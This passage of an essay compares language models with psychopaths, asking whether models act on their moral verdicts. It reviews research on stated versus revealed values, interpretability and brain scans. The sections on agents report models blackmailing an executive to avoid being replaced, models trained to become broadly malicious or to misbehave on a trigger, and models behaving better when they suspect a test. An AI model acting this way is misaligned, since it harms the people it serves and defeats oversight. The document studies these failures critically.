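Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists developed for people: one on sexism, one on racism, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They paired each questionnaire with a task similar to those people give chatbots. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black people moving house, and gave advice on 227 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report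 a colleague who is performing badly.

The researchers first checked reliability by asking the same questions in slightly different forms. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the models gave the same answer to a reworded item 63 per cent of the time on average, and most were about as consistent as the 144 people who answered both versions. Changing only a colon to a question mark left 88 per cent of the answers the same, but reversing the order of the answer options, which makes little difference to people, left only 58 per cent the same. Some answers would have changed by chance, but chance can't explain why reversing the options changed so many more than the question mark did.

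The scores predicted behaviour poorly. The comparison covered 16 models, because one couldn't follow the task instructions. For all five moral foundations, the correlation between the questionnaire and the advice was weak or negative. For sexism and racism it was negative, so the models with the least prejudiced answers tended to do worse in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but dwelt on women's warmth and generosity in their reference letters. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers the caution that developers have trained into a model, while a request for a reference letter doesn't.

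The result for morality is less convincing than the other two. With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The models also gave rather similar advice, favouring care in 44 to 64 per cent of the dilemmas. The scoring is debatable too. In one dilemma, John has to decide whether to have his gentle dog put down after it seriously injured a neighbour's child. Advice to spare the dog lowers a model's score for care, though someone might give that advice out of care for the dog.

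### Stated values and choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from people's choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) and several other papers apply this distinction to language models.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models how far they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in settings such as work in India or religion in the United States. The models then chose between two descriptions of behaviour, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. Their two answers conflicted in 14 to 19 per cent of the 7,392 cases. The paper gives more prominence to an "alignment rate", which was only 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo even though that model's answers matched 81 per cent of the time. The rate is based only on the values that a model rejects, so it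 does not count cases where the model accepts a value and then chooses the action that fits it. Shen and colleagues warn that this lowers the scores.

Some of the conflicts may not be inconsistencies. One model endorsed loyalty in religious matters, but when asked to choose between supporting members of its religious group in every instance and criticising them publicly when it disagreed, it chose to criticise them, as many loyal people would.

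In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 direct questions about which of two values was more important, then had them choose what to do in 3,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system finds that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing the manipulation would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. If the model tells the truth, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. The researchers used these wins and losses to rank 16 values, with a method similar to chess ratings.

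GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th of 16 values when asked directly and first when they had to choose. The stated and revealed rankings correlated at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With so few values, neither correlation differs reliably from zero. The models' stated rankings didn't predict their choices, but there is no good evidence that they predicted the opposite.

Part of the gap between models' stated values and their choices in dilemmas comes from how the researchers asked. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and sometimes let them answer "depends" or say that two values mattered equally. When the direct questions allowed these answers, the researchers could leave out comparisons on which a model had no firm view, and the correlation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But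 when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so very often, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. A forced choice can therefore make a model look inconsistent when it has no settled ranking.

Mahajan and colleagues also reminded each model of its stated ranking of values before giving it the dilemmas. The reminder often made the model's choices match the ranking less closely, and did so consistently for the Claude models. If a model cared about the values it had listed and had merely overlooked them, the reminder should have improved the match.

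Models' choices in dilemmas do seem to be related to their other behaviour. Chiu and colleagues compared how 28 models ranked values, as inferred from their choices, with their scores on HarmBench, a test of whether a model helps people who make harmful requests. Models that favoured privacy (a correlation of 0.51) or truthfulness (0.43) tended to be safer, while those that favoured care tended to be less safe (−0.48). In these dilemmas, a model often shows care by telling a lie or breaking a confidence for somebody's good, so a high rating for care may partly measure how readily it breaks rules. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that caring about people makes a model dangerous. Models from the same developer also share much of their training, so the 28 models provide less evidence than 28 unrelated ones would.

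*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether models follow their stated values more closely when they reason before answering. For each of 500 requests for advice, four models said which of ten broad values their advice should encourage. They then wrote the advice twice, once directly and once after four steps of written reasoning, and another model judged which values each version expressed. The direct advice scored between 0.44 and 0.48 for how well it matched the stated values, on a scale where random labels would score about 0.30 and a perfect match 1. Reasoning first lowered the score by about 0.04 for three models and raised it by 0.02 for the fourth, Gemini 3 Flash.

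Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, the appearance of principled reasoning without the conduct to match. Their method can't distinguish it from real deliberation. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning and left them out of its advice, but someone deliberating properly also considers things and then sets them aside. The scoring treats silence about a value as neutrality, so short, sensible advice can score lower because it omits a value the model had said it would encourage.

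### Agents that call an act unethical and do it

In all these studies, the models only wrote text or picked an option. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send emails or run programs, so it can do harm without anyone taking its advice.

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model manages a company's email and is instructed to promote American interests. It reads that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace it with a system that has a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between goals, the models almost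 never behaved this way.

Some models wrote that what they were about to do was wrong. Grok 3 Beta, for example, called using the affair against the executive risky and unethical, then argued that the threat to its existence made it worth doing. This looks more like judgment without motivation than anything in the questionnaires. Critics of Adina Roskies objected that her patients had judged only what other people should do in stories, but here the model judged its own act just before performing it.

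An internalist can say that the model, like FeldmanHall's volunteers, had some motivation to refrain and a stronger one to go ahead. It is also unclear whether the word "unethical" expressed a judgment. Language models learn from many thrillers, in which blackmailers often reflect on what they are doing, so the model may have produced the remark because it was a likely sentence at that point in the plot.

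The researchers acknowledge that the scenario is artificial. The model learns everything it needs from a handful of emails, and it has few options apart from blackmail and failure. The affair has no other purpose in the story, which suggests that it will matter to the plot. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, so harmful conduct by agents is no longer limited to fictional companies.

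Newer models do much better in the blackmail scenario. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in it completely. It also reports that examples explaining the ethical reasons for good behaviour improved a model more than examples of the good behaviour alone. We would expect this if reasons carry over to new situations better than rules do, as Ruth's did in the boxing lesson. But an imitator could also learn more from examples with explanations, since they contain more to imitate. The scenario has also been public since June 2025, so a newer model may recognise it and give the expected response.

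### Bad conduct that spreads

Developers can also make a model's conduct worse without meaning to. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were clearly malicious. It said, for example, that AI should enslave humans, and that a woman who was tired of her husband should have him killed. The original GPT-4o never answered like this.

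The effect disappeared when the examples contained the same flawed code but the user had requested it for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone didn't cause the change. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant quietly harming the person it is supposed to help. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a trigger. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, but only when the trigger was present.

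These models' stated opinions changed along with their advice, so the experiment doesn't show that they know what is right and no longer care. A model that thinks enslaving people is wrong and doesn't care should still say that it is wrong, but these models said the opposite. The eight questions also didn't cover whether ordinary acts such as hitting or theft are wrong.

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code correctly described its code as insecure when asked. This gives only a small hint about moral verdicts, since describing code as insecure isn't the same as judging it wrong to hand that code to somebody who trusts you.

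An examiner could ask such a model about the punch, the boxing lesson and the poisoned coffee before and after the extra training. If its verdicts stayed the same while its conduct got worse, the training would have led the model to act against its own verdicts. If the verdicts got worse too, the model might have stopped understanding that harm is wrong, or it might be playing a character who doesn't understand this. The examiner couldn't easily tell which, because the training rewarded the model for deceiving people.

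### Models that recognise a test

The prisoners in Blair's study may have answered strictly because they hoped for release. A language model may similarly recognise a test and behave differently as a result, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. This can happen even if the model has no desire to make a good impression, because developers reward good behaviour in exercises that resemble tests, and the model can learn to behave well in anything that looks like one.

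Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mix of test and real conversations and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test conversation as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

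The blackmail experiment suggests that recognising a test can change what a model does. In one version, Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real situation. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the trials in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. Claude's own conclusions determined the two groups, so something else in its reasoning could have influenced both what it concluded and whether it blackmailed the executive.

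If we take the figures at face value, though, a test could greatly understate how often a model resorts to blackmail. Suppose a model recognises a scenario as a test in nine trials out of ten. The examiner would measure a blackmail rate of 0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 55.1, or about 11 per cent, while the rate in situations that the model takes to be real is 55 per cent. If developers make the model better at recognising tests, the measured rate will fall further, even if the model behaves no better in real use.

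Some improvements in models' behaviour may come partly from their suspecting that they are being tested. Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The share of test runs in which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that such thoughts made it behave better. They concluded that the training had probably done some real good, but couldn't say how much.

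Newer models often say when they suspect a test. In the system card (the report published with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model did so in about 13 per cent of the conversations in one automated set of tests. This is a minimum, since a model can respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research saw so many such remarks that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's behaviour without substantial further experiments.

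Moral tests are especially easy to recognise, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot about a runaway train except to test it. This is a minor problem when testing verdicts, since recognising the test doesn't tell the model the facts a verdict may depend on, such as whether a smaller boy agreed to box. It is a much bigger problem for claims about how the model will behave when it thinks nobody is checking. To check such a claim, an examiner could give the model the same job twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once hidden among real requests, and see whether its behaviour changes.

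### Are language models like psychopaths?

In *Moral Appearances* (2010), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that if morality depends on emotion, robots that follow moral rules but have no emotions would be "psychopathic". They would be dangerous because they would follow the rules without caring about anyone the rules protect.

Coeckelbergh argued that a robot that learned to appear emotional and moral might still have a place in our moral life as a quasi-moral being. We can't look into other people's minds either, and human morality already depends on how people appear to each other. Psychopathy is an awkward example for this part of his argument, since superficial charm is one of its traits and people can come to serious harm when they trust a psychopath who appears to care. Language models already imitate concern fairly well, so we need to know whether they act in line with the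 concern they express.

In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz goes further and argues that algorithms can't act for moral reasons or be responsible for what they do, because they feel nothing. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz argues that algorithms are much like a moral zombie, which behaves as a moral person would but feels nothing. She says you need to know what pain feels like to understand what it means to hurt someone. An algorithm can have a list of values with numbers for their importance, but in her view it can't value anything without being able to feel.

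This argument distinguishes language models from psychopaths. A psychopath has felt pain, wants things for himself and minds very much when he doesn't get them. He may know what a broken bone feels like and still not care when someone else breaks one. If Véliz is right, a language model feels nothing and wants nothing, so it lacks even the psychopath's knowledge of what pain is like.

People born unable to feel physical pain pose a difficulty for Véliz, because they can still learn that a blow hurts others and think it wrong to hit them. She could reasonably reply that they have felt fear, grief or humiliation, and can use these to work out what pain must be like. But she would then be conceding that people can understand a harm they have never felt, and would still have to say how much experience they need.

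In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had already argued that a system can be a moral agent, in the sense of a source of good or evil, if it interacts with its surroundings, acts on its own and adapts, even if it has no mind and can't be responsible for anything. Hills doesn't mention feelings in her list of abilities either. Tests of judgment and conduct can't settle whether Véliz is right, because on her view a model that judged every changed case correctly and behaved well for years would still be a zombie if it felt nothing.

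Some language models resemble some psychopathic offenders in that they give the moral verdicts careful people would give and then do serious harm. It would therefore be a mistake to release a prisoner because he sorted eight acts correctly, or to trust an agent because it scored well on a list of dilemmas. But the resemblance is not specific to psychopaths, since everyone who played for real money in the £20 experiment kept some of it while a stranger received shocks.

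The comparison with psychopathy also suggests the wrong explanation, because whatever plays the part of a language model's motives comes from its training and the instructions it is given. A psychopath has mostly ordinary desires, for money, status and comfort, but seems to lack some of the feelings that stop other people from pursuing them regardless of the harm. A language model never had a normal set of human motives from which an illness or injury could remove one.

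A model's conduct is much easier to change than human callousness, which usually persists and has no known quick remedy. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to undo the kind of misalignment that Betley's group had caused. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4 went from almost never misbehaving to blackmailing in nearly every trial when researchers changed some emails. A prisoner's behaviour also depends on his situation, but a psychologist who scores him on the PCL-R assumes that she is measuring a trait that persists across situations.

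With a model, it is not clear whose character the interviewer would be scoring. Betley's group trained a network to be malicious when a trigger appeared and harmless when it didn't. The interviewer would find no callousness without the trigger but might find a great deal with it. Both sets of answers would come from the same network, and neither is better evidence of its real character. Nina also says different things to different people, but we assume that she has her own reasons.

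### Playing a psychopath

Some researchers have told models to play callous characters and then given them moral dilemmas. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When AI “possesses” personality*, described characters to GPT-4 and to ERNIE 4.0, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Some descriptions covered good traits such as altruism, and others covered evil ones such as cruelty and deceit, with each trait set high or low. The researchers compared the models with 370 people on measures like those of the CNI model, except that the score for norms can fall below zero, which means that the answers tend to go against the norms:

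| Who answered | Attention to consequences | Attention to moral norms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, good traits | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, evil traits | 0.20 | −0.21 |
| ERNIE 4.0, good traits | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| ERNIE 4.0, evil traits | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The evil descriptions made GPT-4's responses go against moral norms but didn't change how much consequences affected them. They had almost no effect on ERNIE's responses. Such a large difference between two models suggests that the method mostly measures how a model responds to a role description.

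In a later study by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and others, GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model played characters who were narcissistic, psychopathic, sadistic or Machiavellian (coldly manipulative). Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, by a psychologist who helped create one of the study's questionnaires, describes the results. Among 404 people, those with darker traits tended to pay less attention to moral norms. The models' 2,092 responses showed the same pattern, but their dark characters paid almost no attention to norms, which was far more extreme than any real person. The four kinds of dark character also answered almost identically, although the researchers had explained how they differ.

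In real people, psychopathy is only weakly related to moral verdicts, as Marshall's group found, and many psychopathic offenders judge much as other people do. The models were reproducing the popular stereotype of a villain who openly rejects every rule. A more accurate portrayal would have been harder to notice, because the character would usually have given the ordinary answer.

Even an accurate performance wouldn't mean that the model had anything like psychopathy. If Ruth played a bully convincingly in the school play, her teacher would learn that she knows how bullies talk. Role-play differs from emergent misalignment, in which the model behaved badly in answers to ordinary questions without being asked to play a villain, and from the blackmail experiment, in which the model was instructed to do an office job. An examiner who wants to know whether a model acts on its verdicts should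 therefore check whether it has been given a role and, if so, repeat the test without that role.

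## Can evidence from inside a brain or a model settle what behaviour leaves open?

Ruth and Nina both say that hitting the smaller boy is wrong, and Nina guesses other people's opinions so well that an examiner may never find a question the two girls answer differently. Observing their brains might show that Ruth's verdict depends on information about the boy's pain and Nina's on information about what people say. Researchers have scanned the brains of people with psychopathic traits, hoping to find a similar difference. They can go further with language models, because they can read and change every number in the network.

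### Scans of people who judge alike

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the oxygen in the blood, which shows roughly where nerve cells are more active. In *The Neural Correlates of Moral Decision-Making in Psychopathy*, Glenn, Raine and Schug (2009) scanned 17 members of the public whose psychopathy scores on the PCL-R ranged from 7.4 to 32. The participants judged emotional dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby whose noise will lead terrorists to hiding townspeople, and milder ones, such as whether to keep the money in a lost wallet. The higher a person's score, the less extra activity they showed during the emotional dilemmas in the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain that is thought to respond to signs of distress in others.

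A follow-up letter, *Increased DLPFC activity during moral decision-making in psychopathy* (Glenn, Raine and colleagues, 2009), reported the participants' answers and found no significant link between psychopathy scores and verdicts on the emotional dilemmas. But people with higher scores had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that helps with abstract reasoning and self-control. The letter suggests that while other people rely more on feeling, those with higher scores may work out what society considers appropriate, which would make them rather like Nina.

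But the letter also offers another explanation that fits the same scans. The amygdala may contribute little to moral judgment, and the feelings that psychopaths lack may mainly serve to turn a judgment into action. In that case, psychopaths judge as other people do and lack only the motivation to act on their judgments.

The claim that these people judged alike is also weak. Marshall's group found an average correlation of 0.16 for sacrificial dilemmas, and a study of 17 people would detect a correlation of that size less than one time in ten. Glenn's group checked some additional people from the same population, but the letter doesn't give the number.

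Harenski, Harenski and colleagues (2010), in *Aberrant neural processing of moral violations in criminal psychopaths*, scanned 72 male prisoners while they rated how serious moral violations were, and compared 16 psychopathic men with 16 others. The two groups' ratings were similar, but the psychopathic men showed less activity in the amygdala and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region linked to EVR's troubles.

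A larger and better-controlled study, *Neural correlates of moral and non-moral emotion in female psychopathy* (Harenski, Edwards and colleagues, 2014), showed 157 women in prison three kinds of picture, for example a drunk driver, an angry driver and an ordinary driver. The women rated the moral violation in each picture from 1 to 5. Their ratings were almost unrelated to their psychopathy scores (every correlation was below 0.09), and with this many people a true correlation much above 0.24 is unlikely.

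Women with higher scores had less amygdala activity when they looked at unpleasant pictures of either kind. The researchers had also predicted that the amygdala would respond differently to the drunk driver and the angry one. They didn't find this, but they did find a difference near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, an area that helps people work out what others are thinking. Lower amygdala activity was also associated with the impulsive and antisocial part of the PCL-R, not with the part that covers callousness. This counts against treating low amygdala activity as a sign of not caring.

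### How consistent are the findings?

Lenzen, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, combined the results of 45 experiments on morality, empathy and understanding other people's thoughts. Psychopathy was associated with less activity in several areas, including the amygdala and parts of the prefrontal cortex, and more in the insula. The researchers call these results preliminary and say they can't tell whether the differences cause psychopathy or result from it.

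They also suggest that two of the regions, the midbrain and the inferior parietal cortex, may be specifically connected with moral thinking, because an earlier analysis of psychopathy in general hadn't found them. This is the mistake that Evans and Brandt found in the mouse study, since the two analyses may not differ significantly. One of the areas in the inferior parietal cortex was a single voxel, the smallest unit of a scan.

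The method also misses experiments that find no difference, because it looks for agreement among reported locations and these experiments have none to report. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) compared how often such results appear in original studies and in reviews. The team includes the three researchers whose 2020 review concluded that psychopaths can make moral judgments as well as other people. In 38 original studies of brain structure, 64 per cent of 791 comparisons found no difference linked to psychopathy, but in 45 reviews of this research, only 9 per cent of the results were of that kind. Reviews that recommended uses in court or treatment were no more accurate than the rest.

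The reviews greatly overstate how reliably the brains of psychopaths differ. There may still be real differences, since 36 per cent of comparisons were significant and chance alone should produce only about 5 per cent. But researchers and journals prefer positive results, so the original studies may exaggerate too. Jalava and colleagues counted only studies of the brain's size and shape, because the tasks in activity studies vary too much to compare easily. Their figures are a reason to be suspicious of reviews of brain activity, but they don't show how much those reviews exaggerate.

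### What less activity could mean

Even if future studies confirmed the amygdala result beyond doubt, it would not follow that psychopaths fail to understand harm, because the strength of a reaction is a poor measure of what somebody understands. A nurse who has treated hundreds of broken arms may hardly react to the next one, yet she knows far better than Ruth what the patient's next six weeks will be like. A toddler may react violently to the sight of blood without knowing who is hurt or why.

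The scans compare how active a region is in different people. To tell Ruth from Nina, the examiner needs to know what information the brain uses and whether the verdict would change without it. Lesion patients such as EVR come closest to showing what happens when part of the brain stops contributing, but an injury or a tumour rarely removes only one ability.

### Probes, ablation and steering

A language model represents each word of a text as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and revises the list in many layers before it predicts the next word. Imagine a model whose hidden state has only two numbers. After stories in which somebody suffers, they average 5 and 2. After stories in which nobody does, they average 1 and 2. The first number seems to carry information about suffering, and researchers can do three things with it:

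- A probe reads the number. If a new story produces 4.6, the probe classifies it as a story with suffering, because 4.6 is closer to 5 than to 1. If the probe is usually right about new stories, the information is present in the model.
- An ablation removes the information, for example by setting the number to 3 for every story. If the model then stops condemning the punch in the playground but gives its other verdicts as before, it needed this information to condemn the punch.
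- Steering adds to the number. The researcher raises it from 1 to 5 in a story where nobody suffers. If the model now calls the act wrong, the change was able to alter the verdict.

In a real model, the information is usually spread over thousands of numbers, so researchers work with a "direction", a particular combination of those numbers. They often find it by subtracting the average hidden state for one kind of story from the average for another.

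Each method can mislead. A probe can find information that the model never uses. Ablation can damage the model in a general way, so researchers compare its effects with those of removing something similar at random. It can also miss a second copy of the information elsewhere in the model. Steering may put the model into a state that no ordinary story would produce, so it doesn't show how the model normally reaches a verdict.

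### Is there a moral circuit?

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that produce moral verdicts. They tested 14 small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters each. The models completed phrases such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". The researchers then replaced the output of one attention head, a part that brings in information from earlier words, with its output when the phrase began with "Comforting". They measured how far this moved the model's prediction from words like "wrong" towards words like "good".

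In one model, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral phrases than on neutral ones, such as those about the weather. This doesn't show that those heads are specific to morality, because the neutral phrases also had different endings and different possible answers, which could have produced the difference.

Liga and colleagues took the ten heads in each model that seemed to respond most to morality and tested whether they were responding to moral content, to the judgment of conduct by any standard, or simply to the word "morally". They wrote new pairs of phrases. Some pairs were moral, like the crying child. Others concerned prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), manners (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), taste or evidence. A third group described things, such as a good or bad harvest. Five people who didn't know the intended categories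 rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. They gave the models each pair with and without the word "morally".

For each pair, the researchers calculated how much of the total effect of all the heads came from these ten. They then compared the ten heads' share on moral pairs with their share on pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. A ratio of 2, for example, would suggest a special role in morality. The ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. The heads weren't merely reacting to the word, because without it they still contributed four to five times as much as ten random heads. The models use much the same heads for moral judgments as for the other kinds.

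Ablation gave a similar result. When the phrase included "morally", removing the ten heads typically reduced a model's preference for the better act by 23 per cent in moral pairs and 28 per cent in pairs about the other standards. On scenarios from the ETHICS collection, it reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for random heads. These heads may do something broader even than judging conduct, because without the word "morally" they contributed as much when somebody won or lost a raffle, which involves no conduct to judge.

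The researchers also broke the hidden states down into thousands of simpler components, called features, and picked out those that separated moral from neutral phrases. These features responded mainly to the word "morally" itself at the end of the phrase. They were 70 to 99 per cent as active for a harvest that "is morally" as for a moral act with the same ending, and almost inactive when the moral act appeared without the word. Someone who had tested only moral phrases that ended this way could easily have mistaken these features for a representation of right and wrong.

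Some specifically moral information remained. When the models completed "is a matter of", they chose the right standard for 81 to 92 per cent of the phrases. In seven of the eight models tested further, removing the direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 per cent and weakened other verdicts less. A probe trained on the output of the ten heads also identified which standard applied with 83 per cent accuracy. But it did equally well with ten random heads, so a successful probe proves little about what a particular part of a model does.

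One comparison comes closer to the difference between Ruth and Nina. The researchers wrote 23 sets of "twins", such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. Models often treated the risk to the child as more serious, and they didn't reliably treat it as less serious in any combination of model and wording. Yet removing the neurons that seemed most specific to morality weakened both verdicts about equally. The models' answers depended on who would get hurt, but this ablation didn't reveal what caused this.

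The lack of a separate moral circuit doesn't count against understanding. Ruth may use one general ability to see that hitting is wrong and that leaving the tent behind is foolish, as Sackris believes people do. For her to understand that hitting is wrong, information about the boy's pain has to reach that ability and affect its output. Liga and colleagues didn't isolate such information. They also tested sentence completion, not conversation. When models chose between two labelled options, removing the ten heads had a clear effect in only about half of the models.

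### Good deeds and good grammar

Liga and colleagues could raise moral verdicts in all 14 models by adding a direction calculated from non-moral standards such as manners and prudence. The direction also raised judgments of mere things. If a model relies on a general sense of good and bad, its moral verdicts might affect judgments that have nothing to do with morality.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found that a number of language models give sentences higher grammar ratings when the acts described are more moral. They wrote sentences about 17 acts, ranging from very bad, such as selling fake cancer medicine, to very good, such as donating a kidney to a stranger, and made four versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (r = 0.05). The moral ratings from Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, correlated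 almost perfectly with people's (r = 0.97), but its grammar ratings also rose with the morality of the act (r = 0.45). On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave −3.77 for grammar to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a correct sentence about paying for clean water.

Another set of sentences kept the act the same but varied the price of a background object, such as a $25 or $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen's estimates of value correlated more strongly with the morality of the act (r = 0.73) than with the real price (r = 0.30). GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, rated grammar well, but morality also affected its estimates of value (r = 0.46). Cho and colleagues didn't see such confusion in large closed models, whose developers don't release the weights.

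A moral test alone would have missed the problem, because Qwen's moral ratings were nearly perfect. Cho and colleagues found a direction for morality inside Qwen by comparing good acts with bad ones, and intervened on it while the model rated other things. Its grammar ratings improved, and the correlation between its price estimates and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. So moral information seems to have interfered with the other ratings.

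It is less clear how moral information affects the grammar ratings. Simply removing the direction hadn't given reliable results, so the researchers reversed it, turning a high value into an equally low one. If moral information had just added points to the ratings of good deeds, reversing the direction should have added points to those of bad deeds instead. The effect also varied between layers, so a figure from the best layer will tend to overstate it.

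These results are a reason to be cautious about the label "moral direction". A direction that separates kidney donors from poisoners may partly represent goodness in general, so ablating it wouldn't show that the model's verdict depends on anyone's suffering. The results don't show that Qwen fails to understand harm, since someone could know exactly why abandoning a child is cruel and still be a poor judge of grammar.

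### The reasoning that a model writes

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is much easier to examine than a model's internal workings, but it may not show how the model reached its verdict. A model produces its reasoning the same way it produces its answers, one word at a time, and its training may reward arguments that people find convincing. It may write "the blow would frighten him" because the fear affected its verdict, or because people often write such things before condemning a blow.

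The model reads its written steps back as it continues, so they can change what comes next, and it may be unable to get the answer to a long calculation without them. But a model can usually judge short moral stories with no written reasoning, which is how Wasson's group obtained all their verdicts in 2026. If the model would have given the same verdict without writing an argument, the argument may have contributed nothing.

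As of 2026, a model's written reasoning can suggest what might have produced its verdict, but an examiner still has to check whether that explanation is right. Kim and Flanigan's models, for example, often argued for whatever answer a misleading note had recommended. Most of those models are now old, but a newer model that argues more fluently doesn't necessarily give a more accurate account of how it reached its answer.

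She can do this by editing the text. If the model wrote that the smaller boy would be frightened, she deletes that sentence, or replaces it with a false statement that he enjoys being hit, and lets the model continue. If the verdict never changes, the sentence probably wasn't needed. If it changes, the sentence can affect the verdict, though something the model didn't write down may affect it too.

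### Using both kinds of evidence

Researchers can interpret what they find inside a brain or a model only by relating it to behaviour. They connect the amygdala with distress because of what people are seeing, feeling or doing when it becomes active. Liga and colleagues could tell which phrases were moral only because people had rated them. If an examiner chooses the wrong examples, she will mislabel what she finds, as happened with the features that responded to the word "morally".

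To test a language model, she could start with pairs of stories that differ in how much somebody suffers, and check that the verdicts change as they should. Using half of the stories, she could then look for two directions, one for the victim's suffering and one for what most people would say about the act. She would need some stories about communities that approve of cruelty, because otherwise suffering and disapproval would nearly always occur together. Finally, she could remove each direction while the model judges the other half. These are the results to expect from models that work like three of the children:

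| Information removed | Like Sam | Like Nina | Like Ruth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much the victim suffers | Verdict stays | Verdict changes | Verdict changes |
| What most people would say | Verdict stays | Verdict changes | Verdict stays |

Removing the information about suffering can't separate Nina from Ruth, because Nina needs it to work out what people would say. The second ablation might separate them, but it would have to leave unrelated abilities intact, such as judging grammar and prices. Otherwise the examiner may just have damaged the model. A real model could well use both routes, since its training rewards accurate predictions of what people say. The table would then describe its verdicts on some stories better than on others.

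She can combine a brain scan with a better test of judgment, even though she can't remove information from a prisoner's brain. Suppose she scans prisoners while they look at frightened faces, then pays them, anonymously, for accurate judgments about unfamiliar threats and physical injuries. If the men with the weakest amygdala responses did worse than the others on the threats but not on the injuries, the weak response would probably be a sign of something they don't grasp. If they did as well as the others on both, on Hills's account they might still understand why threats are wrong, and the scan would show only that they react to fear differently.
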